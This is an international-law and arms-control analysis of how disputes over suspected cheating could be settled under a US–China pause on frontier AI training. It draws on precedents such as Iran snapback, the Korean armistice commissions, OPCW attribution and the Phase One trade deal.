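### Two attempts at snapback

In August 2020 the United States tried to start snapback itself. It argued that Resolution 2231 listed it by name as a participant in the deal, and that nobody had amended the list. Nearly all the other Council members replied that a country could not use the deal's penalty after leaving it. The United States declared in September that the sanctions were back, but other governments carried on as before, and the Biden administration dropped the claim the following February. A report by the Security Council's facilitator for the resolution quotes the remaining participants as calling it "fully in force".

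Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments altogether in February 2021. According to IAEA findings in the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), Iran went on to enrich uranium to 60 percent and accumulate nearly 50 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 21 June, interrupting talks on a new agreement.

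Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, after which snapback would no longer be available. In a letter that August, Britain, France and Germany (E3, 2025) said they would start snapback unless Iran reached a diplomatic solution by the end of the month or accepted an extension of the resolution. According to the Iranian Foreign Ministry, the offer came with demands, and Iran insisted that the resolution expire on time.

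The Europeans gave notice on 28 August. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), South Korea, as the Council's president, then proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, but the resolution failed on 19 September. Russia and China had already proposed extending the deal and Resolution 2231 by six months. The Council rejected their proposal on 26 September, with four votes for, nine against and two abstentions, according to the UN's *10006th Meeting (PM)*. The restored sanctions took effect on 28 September, less than three weeks before the right to restore them would have lapsed.

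Iran, Russia and China called the process null and void. They argued that the Europeans had broken their own promises under the deal and so could not enforce it. Iran added that the procedure the Europeans had begun in 2020 was "neither recognized by all participants nor fully exhausted". Russia said the commission had never agreed to begin it.

Russia's claim is weak, because paragraph 36 let any participant refer a complaint without anyone else's agreement. Iran's claim that not everyone recognized the complaint is also hard to reconcile with the 2020 extension, which needed consensus and would have made little sense if the procedure had never started. The argument about exhaustion is stronger, because paragraph 37 required the complaining side to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure, and the Europeans had spent years extending its first stage. But referral to ministers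 and referral to the advisory board were both optional. Resolution 2231 also requires the Council to act when a participant notifies it of what the participant believes is significant non-performance, and does not make the earlier stages a condition.

It is less clear whether a party in breach can still invoke the penalty. The Europeans had formally lifted their sanctions, but Iran complained that it had not received the trade it expected. No court or neutral panel had the power to rule on this, so each side has kept to its own view.

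### Sanctions that only some governments recognize

The reversed vote prevented Russia and China from blocking the return of the sanctions, but they could still obstruct enforcement. Britain, France, the United States and most other Council members say that six earlier sanctions resolutions are back in force, while Russia and China say that snapback never happened and that every restriction ended permanently on 18 October 2025. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that the restored sanctions need a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to investigate violations. The committee works by consensus, so Russia and China could block its reports and its updates to the sanctions list. In April 2026 they rejected the UN's candidates for the panel.

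The Western members could still force a discussion, because the Council decides its agenda by a procedural vote, which no permanent member can veto. They won such a vote in March 2026 by 11 to two, with two abstentions, but still had no working committee. By August the Council had gone a record eight months without agreeing on who should chair its committees, partly because of the quarrel, The National (2026) reported. In September Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to have UN experts continue monitoring the sanctions, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). By 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, whose legal force was still in dispute (Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

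The United States also accuses Russia of ignoring the sanctions. In an editorial on VOA, the US government's broadcaster, a US ambassador said Russia had sent Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, in violation of one of the restored resolutions.

An ordinary referral would have given the Europeans even less. When the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, the Inquirer noted that new penalties were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them. Snapback at least gave willing governments a legal basis for enforcing the old sanctions, and UN staff told member states that those sanctions applied again.

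### How much the procedure caused

The dispute procedure did not cause the deal's original collapse. The United States left without using it, and Iran began abandoning the limits before the Europeans filed a complaint. The procedure also did not cause the bombing of June 2025, which came two months before the Europeans gave notice. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June, the day before Israel attacked (Murphy 2026), but the board belongs to a different organization with its own rules, and the timing does not show that its finding led to the attack.

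The procedure did affect when the Europeans acted, because the approaching expiry of Resolution 2231 gave them a reason to trigger snapback in August 2025, when they might otherwise have kept waiting. Snapback then caused the paralysis of the sanctions committee, since the committee would not have existed without it.

Snapback's effect on inspections is harder to judge. The June attacks led the IAEA to withdraw its inspectors, and it lost track of Iran's uranium. In September, the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran did not provide a required report on the damaged sites. On 20 November, the IAEA's board demanded information without delay and also asked its staff to report on the restored sanctions resolutions. Iran withdrew from the Cairo agreement the same day, according to Security Council Report. Snapback probably contributed to the withdrawal, since those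 resolutions would not otherwise have been on the board's agenda, but inspections were already in serious trouble.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, and Iran retaliated across the region and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire began on 7 April, and by the start of June the United States and Iran were reportedly close to a memorandum that would formally end the war. Snapback came five months before this war, but both countries had already bombed Iran once before snapback. Neither the restored sanctions nor a few more months of consultation seems likely to have made the decisive difference.

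### Why the deadlines slipped

The notice to the Security Council came 2,053 days after the European complaint, enough time for 136 consecutive 15-day periods. The rule on extensions only partly explains the delay, because each extension needed consensus and any one of the three European governments could have refused. They kept waiting because the only serious penalty available would probably have ended the deal.

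A government in this position can wait too long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another 15 days of Iranian enrichment does one unit of harm, while snapback does 20 by ending the deal. If the complaining government looks only at the next 15 days, it will always extend. After ten months it will have suffered 20 units of harm, as much as snapback would have done, and it will still prefer to extend. Waiting can be sensible if a settlement is likely, but a government can easily convince itself at every deadline that one is likely.

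The IAEA's statute obliges its board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. But when the board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025, it similarly put off the report to give Iran more time. It deferred the report again that September, as the UK government (2026) acknowledged, and finally made it 15 months after the finding.

Only the Security Council could change the expiry date of Resolution 2231, so it was the one deadline the participants could not postpone among themselves, and it finally made the Europeans act. An AI agreement could similarly limit postponement by allowing each complaint a single extension, after which the complaining side would have to withdraw the complaint or act on it. But some disputes need more time, and a fixed date could force a government to choose between dropping its complaint and ending the pause.

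A better rule might require the accused side to give something in return for extra time. If it wanted another 15 days to explain a suspicious cluster, for instance, it would first have to let inspectors copy the cluster's job records. The Europeans tried something like this in August 2025, when they attached demands to their offer of an extension. But the resolution was due to expire in only seven weeks, so Iran had little to gain from more time. Such conditions should start with the first extension, while the accused side still has a reason to want one.

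### Something left to withhold

Snapback was meant to deter Iran by threatening to take away the economic benefits of the deal. Most of those benefits disappeared in 2018, when the United States restored its own sanctions and threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. By early 2020, according to the Wolters Kluwer analysis, SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks, had cut off Iranian banks, and hardly anyone had used the special channel European governments had set up for trade with Iran. The Europeans could still threaten to end Iran's formal sanctions relief, but American pressure had already removed much of its value.

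This helps explain why their complaint did not stop Iran from enriching uranium to 60 percent. The restored sanctions, which included a ban on enrichment itself, must still have mattered to Iran, because it fought hard against them. But Iran could expect Russia and China not to enforce them, so the threat was weaker than in 2015, when all eight parties supported it.

Using the penalty further weakened the Europeans' position. Once the sanctions were back, the Europeans could offer to lift them but could no longer threaten to restore them. The penalty also restored all six resolutions at once, whether Iran had installed a few extra centrifuges or thousands. A penalty this large is hard to use against a small breach, so it does little to deter one.

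### A penalty when both sides are pausing

A reciprocal AI pause might have no old sanctions to restore. The closest equivalent to snapback would be letting the complaining side resume training a fixed number of days after it gave notice, unless both governments agreed to continue the pause. No third party would have to cooperate, so nobody could obstruct the penalty as Russia and China did with snapback.

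This threat would be more believable than the European one. Under the invented payoffs used earlier, pausing while the rival races is worth 0 and racing alongside it is worth 4. A government that is certain its rival is cheating therefore gains by resuming, whereas the Europeans expected to lose by starting snapback, so it would have less reason to keep extending its deadlines. But the same incentive makes false alarms more dangerous, because if the rival was complying, both governments fall from 10, the value of a mutual pause, to 4.

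The agreement could soften this by limiting how much the complaining side may resume. A side that complained of one forbidden training run of 10^26 FLOP, for example, might be allowed one run of the same size while the rest of the pause continued. The law of treaties might require special wording for this. Such a limit would restore the balance between the two powers, but it would reduce safety, because there could then be two forbidden models instead of one. It would also give a government that wanted to train such a model a reason to invent a complaint.

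Iran's gradual withdrawal shows another difficulty with partial resumption, which is that some of its effects can't be undone. Iran's foreign ministry says it chose steps it could reverse, but by January 2020 the Europeans thought the consequences were increasingly irreversible. Even after a government switches centrifuges off, its engineers keep what they learned from running them. Engineers would also keep what they learned from training a model in response to a complaint, even if the government later deleted the model.

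The two governments could instead keep the pause in place and withhold something else. The United States and its allies might release advanced chips to China in installments, for example, and stop if a complaint against China remained unresolved. China would need comparable leverage over the United States, perhaps through its exports of refined rare earth metals. Without it, China would be in Iran's position, because the procedure could hurt only China. Each government would also have to avoid restricting these goods over other disputes. If the United States had already stopped the chip sales because of a dispute over Taiwan, it could not threaten to stop them again over a training run.

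Deposits might be more reliable. At the start of the pause, each side could place, say, 50,000 advanced chips in sealed storage in a third country, get some back after each year without an unresolved complaint, and lose the rest if it committed a serious breach. Both would then have a stake that a trade dispute could not easily remove. The deposit would have to be large, since a state that expected a decisive advantage from a secret model might willingly give up 50,000 chips. The country holding the chips would also need to know when to hand them over, and two governments that disagreed about whether a breach had occurred would give it opposite instructions.

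## Who decides when the two sides disagree

If another body could decide whether a breach had occurred, a country holding chips deposited by the United States and China would not need both countries to agree on what to do with the chips. Podvig and Woolf point out that the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow never created such a body.

A forum for an AI pause could make findings in four ways. It could require both parties to agree, let a wider council of governments vote, give a neutral member the deciding vote, or have experts publish a report that nobody votes on.

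| How the forum decides | Who can block a true finding | Who can force a false finding | What happens in a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties agree | The accused side | Nobody, unless the accused side signs under pressure | No finding; each side acts on its own view |
| A wider council votes | The accused side, with enough friends to prevent a majority | The complaining side, with enough friends to form one | The motion fails, and the accused side can claim it was cleared |
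| A neutral member has the deciding vote | The neutral, siding with the accused | The neutral, siding with the accuser | None, unless the neutral abstains or the seat is empty |
| Experts report and nobody votes | The experts, or an accused side that keeps them out | The experts, though no government has to accept it | The experts publish their disagreement; each government judges for itself |

### Korea: two sides and no referee

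The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 barred both sides from bringing additional weapons into Korea, although each could replace worn-out ones piece for piece through five ports of entry. *The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953) created a Military Armistice Commission of ten officers to supervise the armistice. The UN Command, the American-led force that had defended South Korea, appointed five, and North Korea and China jointly appointed the other five. The commission had no chairman and was supposed to settle violations "through negotiations", so it could not find a side in breach unless that side's own officers agreed.

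A second body, the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, was supposed to establish the facts independently. The UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland as members, while North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. A country counted as neutral if its troops had not fought in Korea. Either side could request an inspection without the other's consent. But the neutral commission could act only when equal numbers of members from each pair of countries were present, and the armistice commission could not take final action on an inspection report until the neutral commission had evaluated it.

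In October 1953 the UN Command requested an inspection of an airfield at Uiju, in the North, after receiving intelligence that North Korea had smuggled in jet fighters in containers. Jonsson (2006), in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, describes what followed. The Polish and Czechoslovak members of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC) at first refused to send a team, then objected to a supposed mistake in the request. When inspectors reached the airfield, they found no containers. The Swiss member asked for the flight log, which might have shown when the fighters had arrived, but the base commander refused. The Czechoslovaks wanted to report that the fighters had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not agree, so the commission sent no report. A northern complaint about prison camps in the South had ended the same way that August.

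The UN Command suspended the inspections in the South in 1956 and the ban on new weapons in 1957. Both times it cited northern violations that no joint body had confirmed. American officials had found those violations hard to prove, according to Jonsson, and the United States also wanted to station nuclear-capable weapons in South Korea. The requirement that both sides agree had prevented a finding, but it did not preserve the freeze, because the complaining side acted on its own judgment.

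Without a referee, accusations also became very easy to make. Jonsson (2009), in *Peace-keeping in the Korean Peninsula*, reproduces the two sides' tallies for 1953 to 1994. The UN Command charged the North with 425,271 violations, and the North charged the UN Command with 835,573. In 1987 the UN Command counted about 105,000 violations, 92,293 of them for guards not wearing armbands. Jonsson doubts both sides' figures.

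The armistice commission was still useful as a place to talk. After North Korea seized an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, in 1968, the two sides used the commission to negotiate the crew's release. In exchange, the United States signed a false confession, which it repudiated immediately. So even a rule that requires the accused side's consent can produce a false finding if the accuser has something the accused badly wants back.

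### Biological weapons: a hearing without a verdict

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A member with a complaint can call a consultative meeting of all the members, but they decide by consensus, so the accused state can block a finding.

Cuba used this procedure in 1997. It alleged that an American government plane had released a crop-eating insect, *Thrips palmi*, over the island the previous October. The United States said the pilot had only emitted smoke to make the plane visible to a Cuban airliner. A British ambassador chaired a three-day meeting of the members in Geneva in August, and governments then sent in comments. In December the chairman reported that the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time had made a definitive conclusion impossible.

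In September 2022 the members heard a Russian complaint that the United States was supporting military biological work at laboratories in Ukraine. The Americans and Ukrainians replied that the laboratories worked on public health. The meeting ended without consensus, and Russia took its complaint to the UN Security Council, where it proposed a commission of inquiry. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, three Council members voted against and ten abstained. It needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto.

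Neither complaint looks well founded, and the consensus rule prevented a false finding against the United States. But the rule also let Cuba and Russia block any finding that cleared it. This would be a serious weakness in an AI pause, where an innocent government would want a finding of compliance to stop its rival from resuming training.

### Outvoting Russia over Syria

From 2015 to 2017 a joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW, the chemical weapons organization, identified those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council. Britain proposed that the OPCW do the work itself, since no state has a veto there. In June 2018 its members approved this by 82 votes to 24, and the organization created an Investigation and Identification Team.

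In April 2020 the team reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). That July, the Executive Council endorsed action against Syria by 29 votes to three, with nine abstentions. Syria did not meet the Council's demands, and in April 2021 the full membership voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office. In January 2023 the team attributed the 2018 chlorine attack on Douma to the Syrian air force. That November, the members voted 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions, to recommend restricting sales of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria.

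The two bodies count abstentions differently. The full membership needs two-thirds of the votes cast for and against, so abstentions do not count. The 69 votes in favor in 2023 were 87 percent of that total but came from only about 36 percent of the organization's 193 members. The Executive Council needs two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The July 2020 proposal passed there with one vote to spare and would have failed if two of its supporters had abstained.

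The findings did little to change Syria's behavior. Jakob's *Allegations of and reactions to chemical weapon use* reports that 20 questions about Syria's declared weapons were still open in 2023 and that Syria resolved none that year. Reports of chemical attacks had ended in 2019, before the team published its first finding. The team's existence might have made Syrian commanders more cautious, but the fighting had also subsided by then. Cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

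The votes gave willing governments a common basis for restricting trade and pursuing prosecutions, but they also deepened the split within the OPCW. Russia's representative complained that the team worked "almost autonomously", outside the Executive Council's control. Notte, who interviewed officials on both sides, found that members increasingly saw these disputes as part of the wider confrontation between Russia and the West.

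Jakob records that China also objected to the team, so it would probably resist a similar majority rule for AI, especially if most of the council's members were American allies. If enough members were friendly to China, the United States would have the same objection. Many governments would also be reluctant to vote against either power. Forty-five abstained in 2023 when Syria was accused, and far more governments depend on trade with the United States or China.

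### Who could hold the deciding vote

The Korean armistice also gave a neutral member the deciding vote. More than 22,000 Chinese and North Korean prisoners held by the UN Command refused to go home. A Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission, made up of India and the four countries on the supervisory commission, took charge of them. India chaired the commission, which decided by majority vote.

The United States had wanted the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission to decide by unanimity so that Sweden and Switzerland could stop it from forcing prisoners to return, according to a State Department telegram sent during the negotiations. In December 1953 the commission's interim report (Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission, 1953) passed by three votes to none. India voted for it with Poland and Czechoslovakia, while Sweden and Switzerland abstained and wrote their own report.

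The negotiators had also agreed on a default in case the prisoners' fate remained unsettled. Anyone who still refused to go home would become a civilian after 120 days. The UN Command reported to the United Nations that this kept either side from delaying the prisoners' release. As the deadline approached in January 1954, India refused to declare them civilians and handed them back to their captors. The UN Command then released the prisoners it held. An AI agreement that relies on a neutral party to decide would need a similar default, because that party may prefer not to decide.

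The United States and China both accepted outside rulings on trade by joining the World Trade Organization, although the United States later blocked appointments to the organization's appeals body until that body stopped functioning in 2019. They have been much less willing to accept such rulings on security. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling that it had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua. China refused to take part in an arbitration over the South China Sea and called the 2016 award "null and void". Neither government seems likely to let a foreign judge decide whether it must keep pausing while it believes the other is cheating.

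The two sides might accept a neutral vote on narrower questions, such as how to count training done in several batches. Singapore could plausibly supply neutral members, since it has close military ties with the United States and extensive trade with China. Switzerland has long experience as a host and go-between. Sweden would be harder for Beijing to accept than it was in 1953, because it joined NATO in 2024. India's border dispute with China would probably rule it out as the sole decider.

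Any small country in this role would come under pressure. In 1955 Washington tried to persuade Sweden and Switzerland to leave the supervisory commission in Korea, according to Jonsson. Both refused, partly because leaving on American terms would have caused trouble with China and the Soviet Union. The State Department's *U.S. Efforts to Secure the Withdrawal of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission* shows that Washington was still trying to remove the commission in 1956. North Korea expelled the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995, when it no longer regarded either country as neutral.

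Individual experts might be safer than governments, particularly if neither party could remove them during a case. The two sides should choose them before any dispute arises, to avoid the gap in the Iran deal, which had no procedure for picking the independent member of its advisory board. Each side could strike names from a long list, with three of the remaining people drawn at random for each case. If each expert had a 10 percent chance of deciding wrongly, and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). The real figure would be higher, because all three would see the same evidence and could make the same mistake.

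### How far a technical report could go

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain asked the OPCW to check its analysis. Two laboratories confirmed that the patients had been exposed to a toxic chemical, and two others found it in samples from the scene. In its published summary, the OPCW supported Britain's identification of the agent and noted its high purity, but did not say who had made or used it.

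Russia disputed the report anyway. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov publicly identified one of the laboratories, in Switzerland, and claimed it had found traces of a different agent, BZ. The OPCW replied that the BZ compound came from a control sample used to check the laboratories' work. The report made Britain's case more credible, but more than 20 governments had already expelled Russian diplomats in March, before it was published.

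A technical report could settle more in an AI dispute, because investigators would usually know who owned the cluster. Suppose experts examined the logs, reran parts of the training and concluded that the company had trained one model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP under a limit of 10^26. Few governments would need a vote to conclude that this exceeded the limit. But no technical report could settle whether twelve smaller batches counted as one run, or whether a government had done enough to stop a company that deceived it.

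Experts can disagree, and they can face political pressure. After the Douma attack, an OPCW engineer disputed the official account of how two chlorine cylinders had reached the site. His assessment leaked, and Russia used it to attack the investigation. Publishing dissents with the main report would make it harder to portray them later as suppressed evidence. In Korea, individual inspectors could submit their own reports, but the armistice commission had to treat these "as information only". An AI forum should give such reports more weight, or at least publish them, so that one side's experts cannot silence the others by refusing to sign a joint report.

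A willingness to criticize one's own side also helps. After an exchange of gunfire on the Korean border in May 2020, the UN Command concluded that both North and South Korea had violated the armistice, NK News reported. South Korea is an ally of the United States, which leads the command, so the finding is hard to dismiss as simple side-taking.

### Should the decision be binding?

A binding decision would formally clear a government that had complied, which consultation cannot do. It could also trigger consequences without further negotiation. The United States and Iran accepted binding decisions on financial claims in 1981, soon after the hostage crisis, by creating a tribunal with three members from each country and three neutral ones. The tribunal awarded American claimants more than $2 billion, paid from Iranian money already deposited in a Dutch bank, so claimants did not have to persuade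 Tehran to pay each time.

The case against binding decisions is that governments are more willing to let others decide about money than about national security. If a panel wrongly cleared a cheating state, a binding decision would require its rival to stay paused while the cheating state moved ahead. If it wrongly found a breach, an innocent state could lose its deposit or face a rival entitled to resume training. Either government could also ignore the panel.

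A nonbinding finding can still have a large effect if both sides trust the panel. Under the invented payoffs used earlier, a government leaves the pause once it thinks the chance of a breach exceeds one-third. Suppose it puts that chance at 40 percent, and a panel that is right nine times out of ten then finds no breach. The chance falls to about 7 percent, so the government prefers to stay. If it thinks the panel would have cleared its rival whatever the evidence, the chance remains 40 percent and it still wants to leave. A binding rule would matter most in this second case, but the government would also be most tempted to disregard it then.

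The two powers would be more likely to accept binding decisions about deposits and the meaning of technical terms than about whether they may leave the pause. For example, a neutral panel could order a third country to release 50,000 deposited chips, or decide that twelve batches count as one run in future cases. It could also publish a finding, with reasons, on whether a secret run had occurred, but let each government decide whether to leave the pause.

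## What each side may do while a case is open

A panel needs time to reach a finding, so a government that has accused its rival of secret training has to decide what its own developers may do in the meantime. The agreement could impose a standstill, which would require both sides to keep to the pause while the panel hears the complaint. Without such a clause, general international law applies, which leaves the complaining side a good deal of freedom.

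### Suspending a treaty over a breach

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969, covers how states make and end treaties. China is a party to it, and the United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

Under Article 60, if one party to a two-sided treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if it is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". A secret run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP when the limit is 10^26 would almost certainly qualify, but submitting a chip inventory a week late would not. If the two powers brought their allies into the pause, a single party could still suspend the treaty for itself, provided the breach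 radically changed every party's position. Lawyers usually cite disarmament treaties as the example, and an AI pause would be similar.

Under Article 65, the complaining side must tell the other what it intends to do and why, then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If nobody objects, it may go ahead. An accused government would surely object, and the two sides would then have to seek a settlement by peaceful means, such as negotiation or arbitration. If they had not settled after 12 months, either could start conciliation, which produces a nonbinding report.

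Taken literally, this is a long standstill. A cheat with 100,000 chips could finish three 29-day runs during the notice period and another twelve during the following year. The complaining side would therefore claim special urgency, which the Convention does not define. Governments have not always waited three months. In the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile, the United States set a 60-day deadline and suspended its own obligations on the day it gave notice of withdrawal. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had acted prematurely when it ended a treaty about dams on the Danube with six days' notice, but no court would have automatic jurisdiction over a pause between the United States and China.

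Waiting for a finding also carries a legal risk. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that knows of a breach but acts as if it accepts that the treaty remains in force can lose the right to suspend the treaty over that breach. An AI agreement should therefore say that a government does not lose any rights by waiting for a finding.

### Countermeasures

A government can also leave the treaty fully in force and take a countermeasure, which is a temporary breach of its own obligations meant to make a wrongdoer comply. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its articles on state responsibility, which courts often treat as a guide to customary law. The government can breach a different obligation from the one the wrongdoer broke. If China trained a forbidden model, for example, the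 United States could hold back chips it had promised under a separate agreement.

Before taking countermeasures, the complaining side must call on the other side to comply, announce what it plans to do, and offer to negotiate. It may act before the announcement if delay would make the countermeasures ineffective, for example by freezing money that the other side could move overnight. Countermeasures may not involve force, although force is a possibility in some drafts of an AI agreement.

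Countermeasures must also be proportionate. When France stopped Pan Am from changing to a different size of plane in London on flights from the American west coast, the United States ordered the suspension of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. A tribunal accepted this, even though it was somewhat harsher than the French restriction, because a principle of air transport policy was at stake. The International Court of Justice was stricter with Czechoslovakia, which had diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned its part of their joint dam project. The court found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

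A countermeasure must be reversible as far as possible. The Commission accepted that some effects may be permanent, but wrote that a state with several effective options should choose one that lets it return to its obligations. This is a strong reason not to respond by training a frontier model when withholding chips might work. A state that takes a countermeasure based on mistaken facts is responsible for its own breach, so a government that acted when it was only 60 percent sure of a secret run would take a considerable legal risk.

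An open case blocks countermeasures only if the wrongful conduct has stopped and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides. The International Law Commission reasoned that such a tribunal could order interim protection, making countermeasures unnecessary. Political bodies do not count, nor does a tribunal whose members have not yet been appointed. Since a joint commission of two delegations cannot bind either side, the complaining side could file a complaint there and still take countermeasures while the case is open.

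The parties can agree to stricter rules on retaliation than the default law sets. Members of the World Trade Organization, for instance, need its authorization before they retaliate. Even under the default law, a government that takes countermeasures must still follow any dispute procedure it has agreed to.

### If the pause is only a pledge

None of these limits would apply to a pause that was not legally binding, which the two powers might well prefer. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That sounds much more like a political pledge than a treaty. If an AI pause took the same form, either side could resume training immediately without breaking international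 law. Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion, and it does not have to be announced in advance, proportionate or reversible.

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 rested on pledges of this kind. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and on 1 September it began a large series prepared in secret. The United States managed an underground test two weeks later, but did not start a major atmospheric series until the following April.

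A pledge can still include a complaint procedure and a standstill, and governments may take them seriously. The American government regarded the Iran nuclear deal as a set of political commitments, yet Iran cited paragraph 36 of the deal to defend its departures from it.

### Leaving without a finding

Many arms control treaties let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests". Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys these clauses. The START treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, its successor New START required three, and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons requires twelve.

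The withdrawing government decides for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger. It does not have to prove or even allege a breach. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush cited the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states, so a commission that hears questions about compliance had nothing to examine.

North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then reversed the decision just before it took effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it claimed that only one day of the old notice period remained. Many governments still do not recognize that withdrawal. An AI agreement could prevent this trick by requiring a government that cancels its notice to serve a full new notice period if it later decides to leave.

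Finke proposes a withdrawal clause with four months' notice, mainly because a country outside the agreement might start building a cluster large enough to compete. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so the parties would have time to stay ahead. This reasoning is weaker when one party suspects another, because the suspect may already have the chips and could finish four 29-day training runs in that time.

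If the notice period for withdrawal were shorter than a case, the complaining side could be free to train before the forum had finished. For example, if a case took 65 days and withdrawal needed only 30 days' notice, a side that gave notice on the day it complained could start training on day 30. Giving notice would commit it to little, since the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets a state revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect.

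The drafters could make the notice period for withdrawal at least as long as the longest possible case, or bar withdrawal over a suspected breach until the forum reports. A government could get around the second rule by citing some other extraordinary event as its reason. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. But governments might then refuse to sign, and one that signed and later felt trapped could break the agreement.

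### A complaint procedure the two powers have already signed

The Phase One trade deal, which the United States and China signed in January 2020, set rules for what each side may do while a dispute is open. In the deal, China promised to protect American intellectual property, stop forcing companies to hand over technology, and buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years.

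The *Economic and Trade Agreement*, published by the Office of the US Trade Representative, had the US and China each set up an office to receive the other's complaints. It created no joint body with the power to rule on them. The accused side has 10 working days to assess a complaint, and designated officials have 21 days from its receipt to settle it. If they fail, a deputy trade representative and a Chinese vice minister have until day 45. The complaining side can then ask for a meeting between the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier, which must take place within 30 days. These steps add up to about 75 days. The two sides must then consult about a response to the harm, but the agreement sets no deadline for this.

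Either of the two senior officials can skip the lower levels if a matter is urgent. The officials still have 30 days to meet, but if they cannot schedule a meeting in that time, the complaining side may act without one. The accused side therefore gains little by making its vice premier unavailable.

If consultation fails, the complaining side may suspend one of its own obligations or take some other measure "in a proportionate way that it considers appropriate". The accused side can demand an urgent meeting before the measure takes effect. After that, if it believes the complaining side acted in good faith, it may not retaliate or challenge the measure. If it believes the complaining side acted in bad faith, its remedy is to withdraw from the whole agreement, which takes 60 days.

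The bar on retaliation was meant to prevent a cycle of tariffs and counter-tariffs. But the accused side decides whether its accuser acted in good faith, so the bar restrains only a government willing to admit that its accuser did. If the accuser acted in good faith but was mistaken, an innocent government must either accept the penalty or leave the agreement. It might accept a few months of tariffs on soybeans. Under an AI pause, accepting the penalty would mean letting its rival train a frontier model in response to a breach that never happened.

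Robert Lighthizer, then the US Trade Representative, promised that the procedure would have "real teeth", as the Carnegie Endowment (2020) reported. But *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (2020), a post on a trade law blog, pointed out that the Trump administration already imposed tariffs whenever it was unhappy with China, and questioned why China would respond differently without a neutral ruling against it.

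### Five years without a known case

China bought only 57 percent of the goods and services it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021. It spent $288.8 billion, less than if it had kept spending at the 2017 level (Hsieh, 2022). The pandemic and China's search for other suppliers of food and energy were partly responsible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026).

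The complaint procedure is confidential, and nobody outside the two governments seems to know whether either of them ever used it. *Why Not Use the Phase One Deal's Enforcement Mechanism?* (2025) takes an April 2024 answer from Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, to mean that the United States had not used it, but calls the answer "a little unclear".

In October 2025 the United States instead opened an investigation under Section 301 of its own Trade Act, which lets it impose tariffs without going through any international procedure. USTR's notice, *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), put the shortfall in purchases at more than $217 billion and accused China of breaking its promises on technology and intellectual property. It referred to five years of "engagement" but did not mention the dispute chapter, and *Why Not Use the Phase One Deal's Enforcement Mechanism?*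 raised the question of whether this engagement had gone through that chapter or another channel. The following February, China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and told Washington not to "shift blame" (Wang, 2026, *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal*).

The Congressional Research Service reported no outcome as of May 2026. That September, Trump and Xi extended a separate tariff truce, and the two governments agreed to work out tariff reductions through a new Board of Trade, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026).

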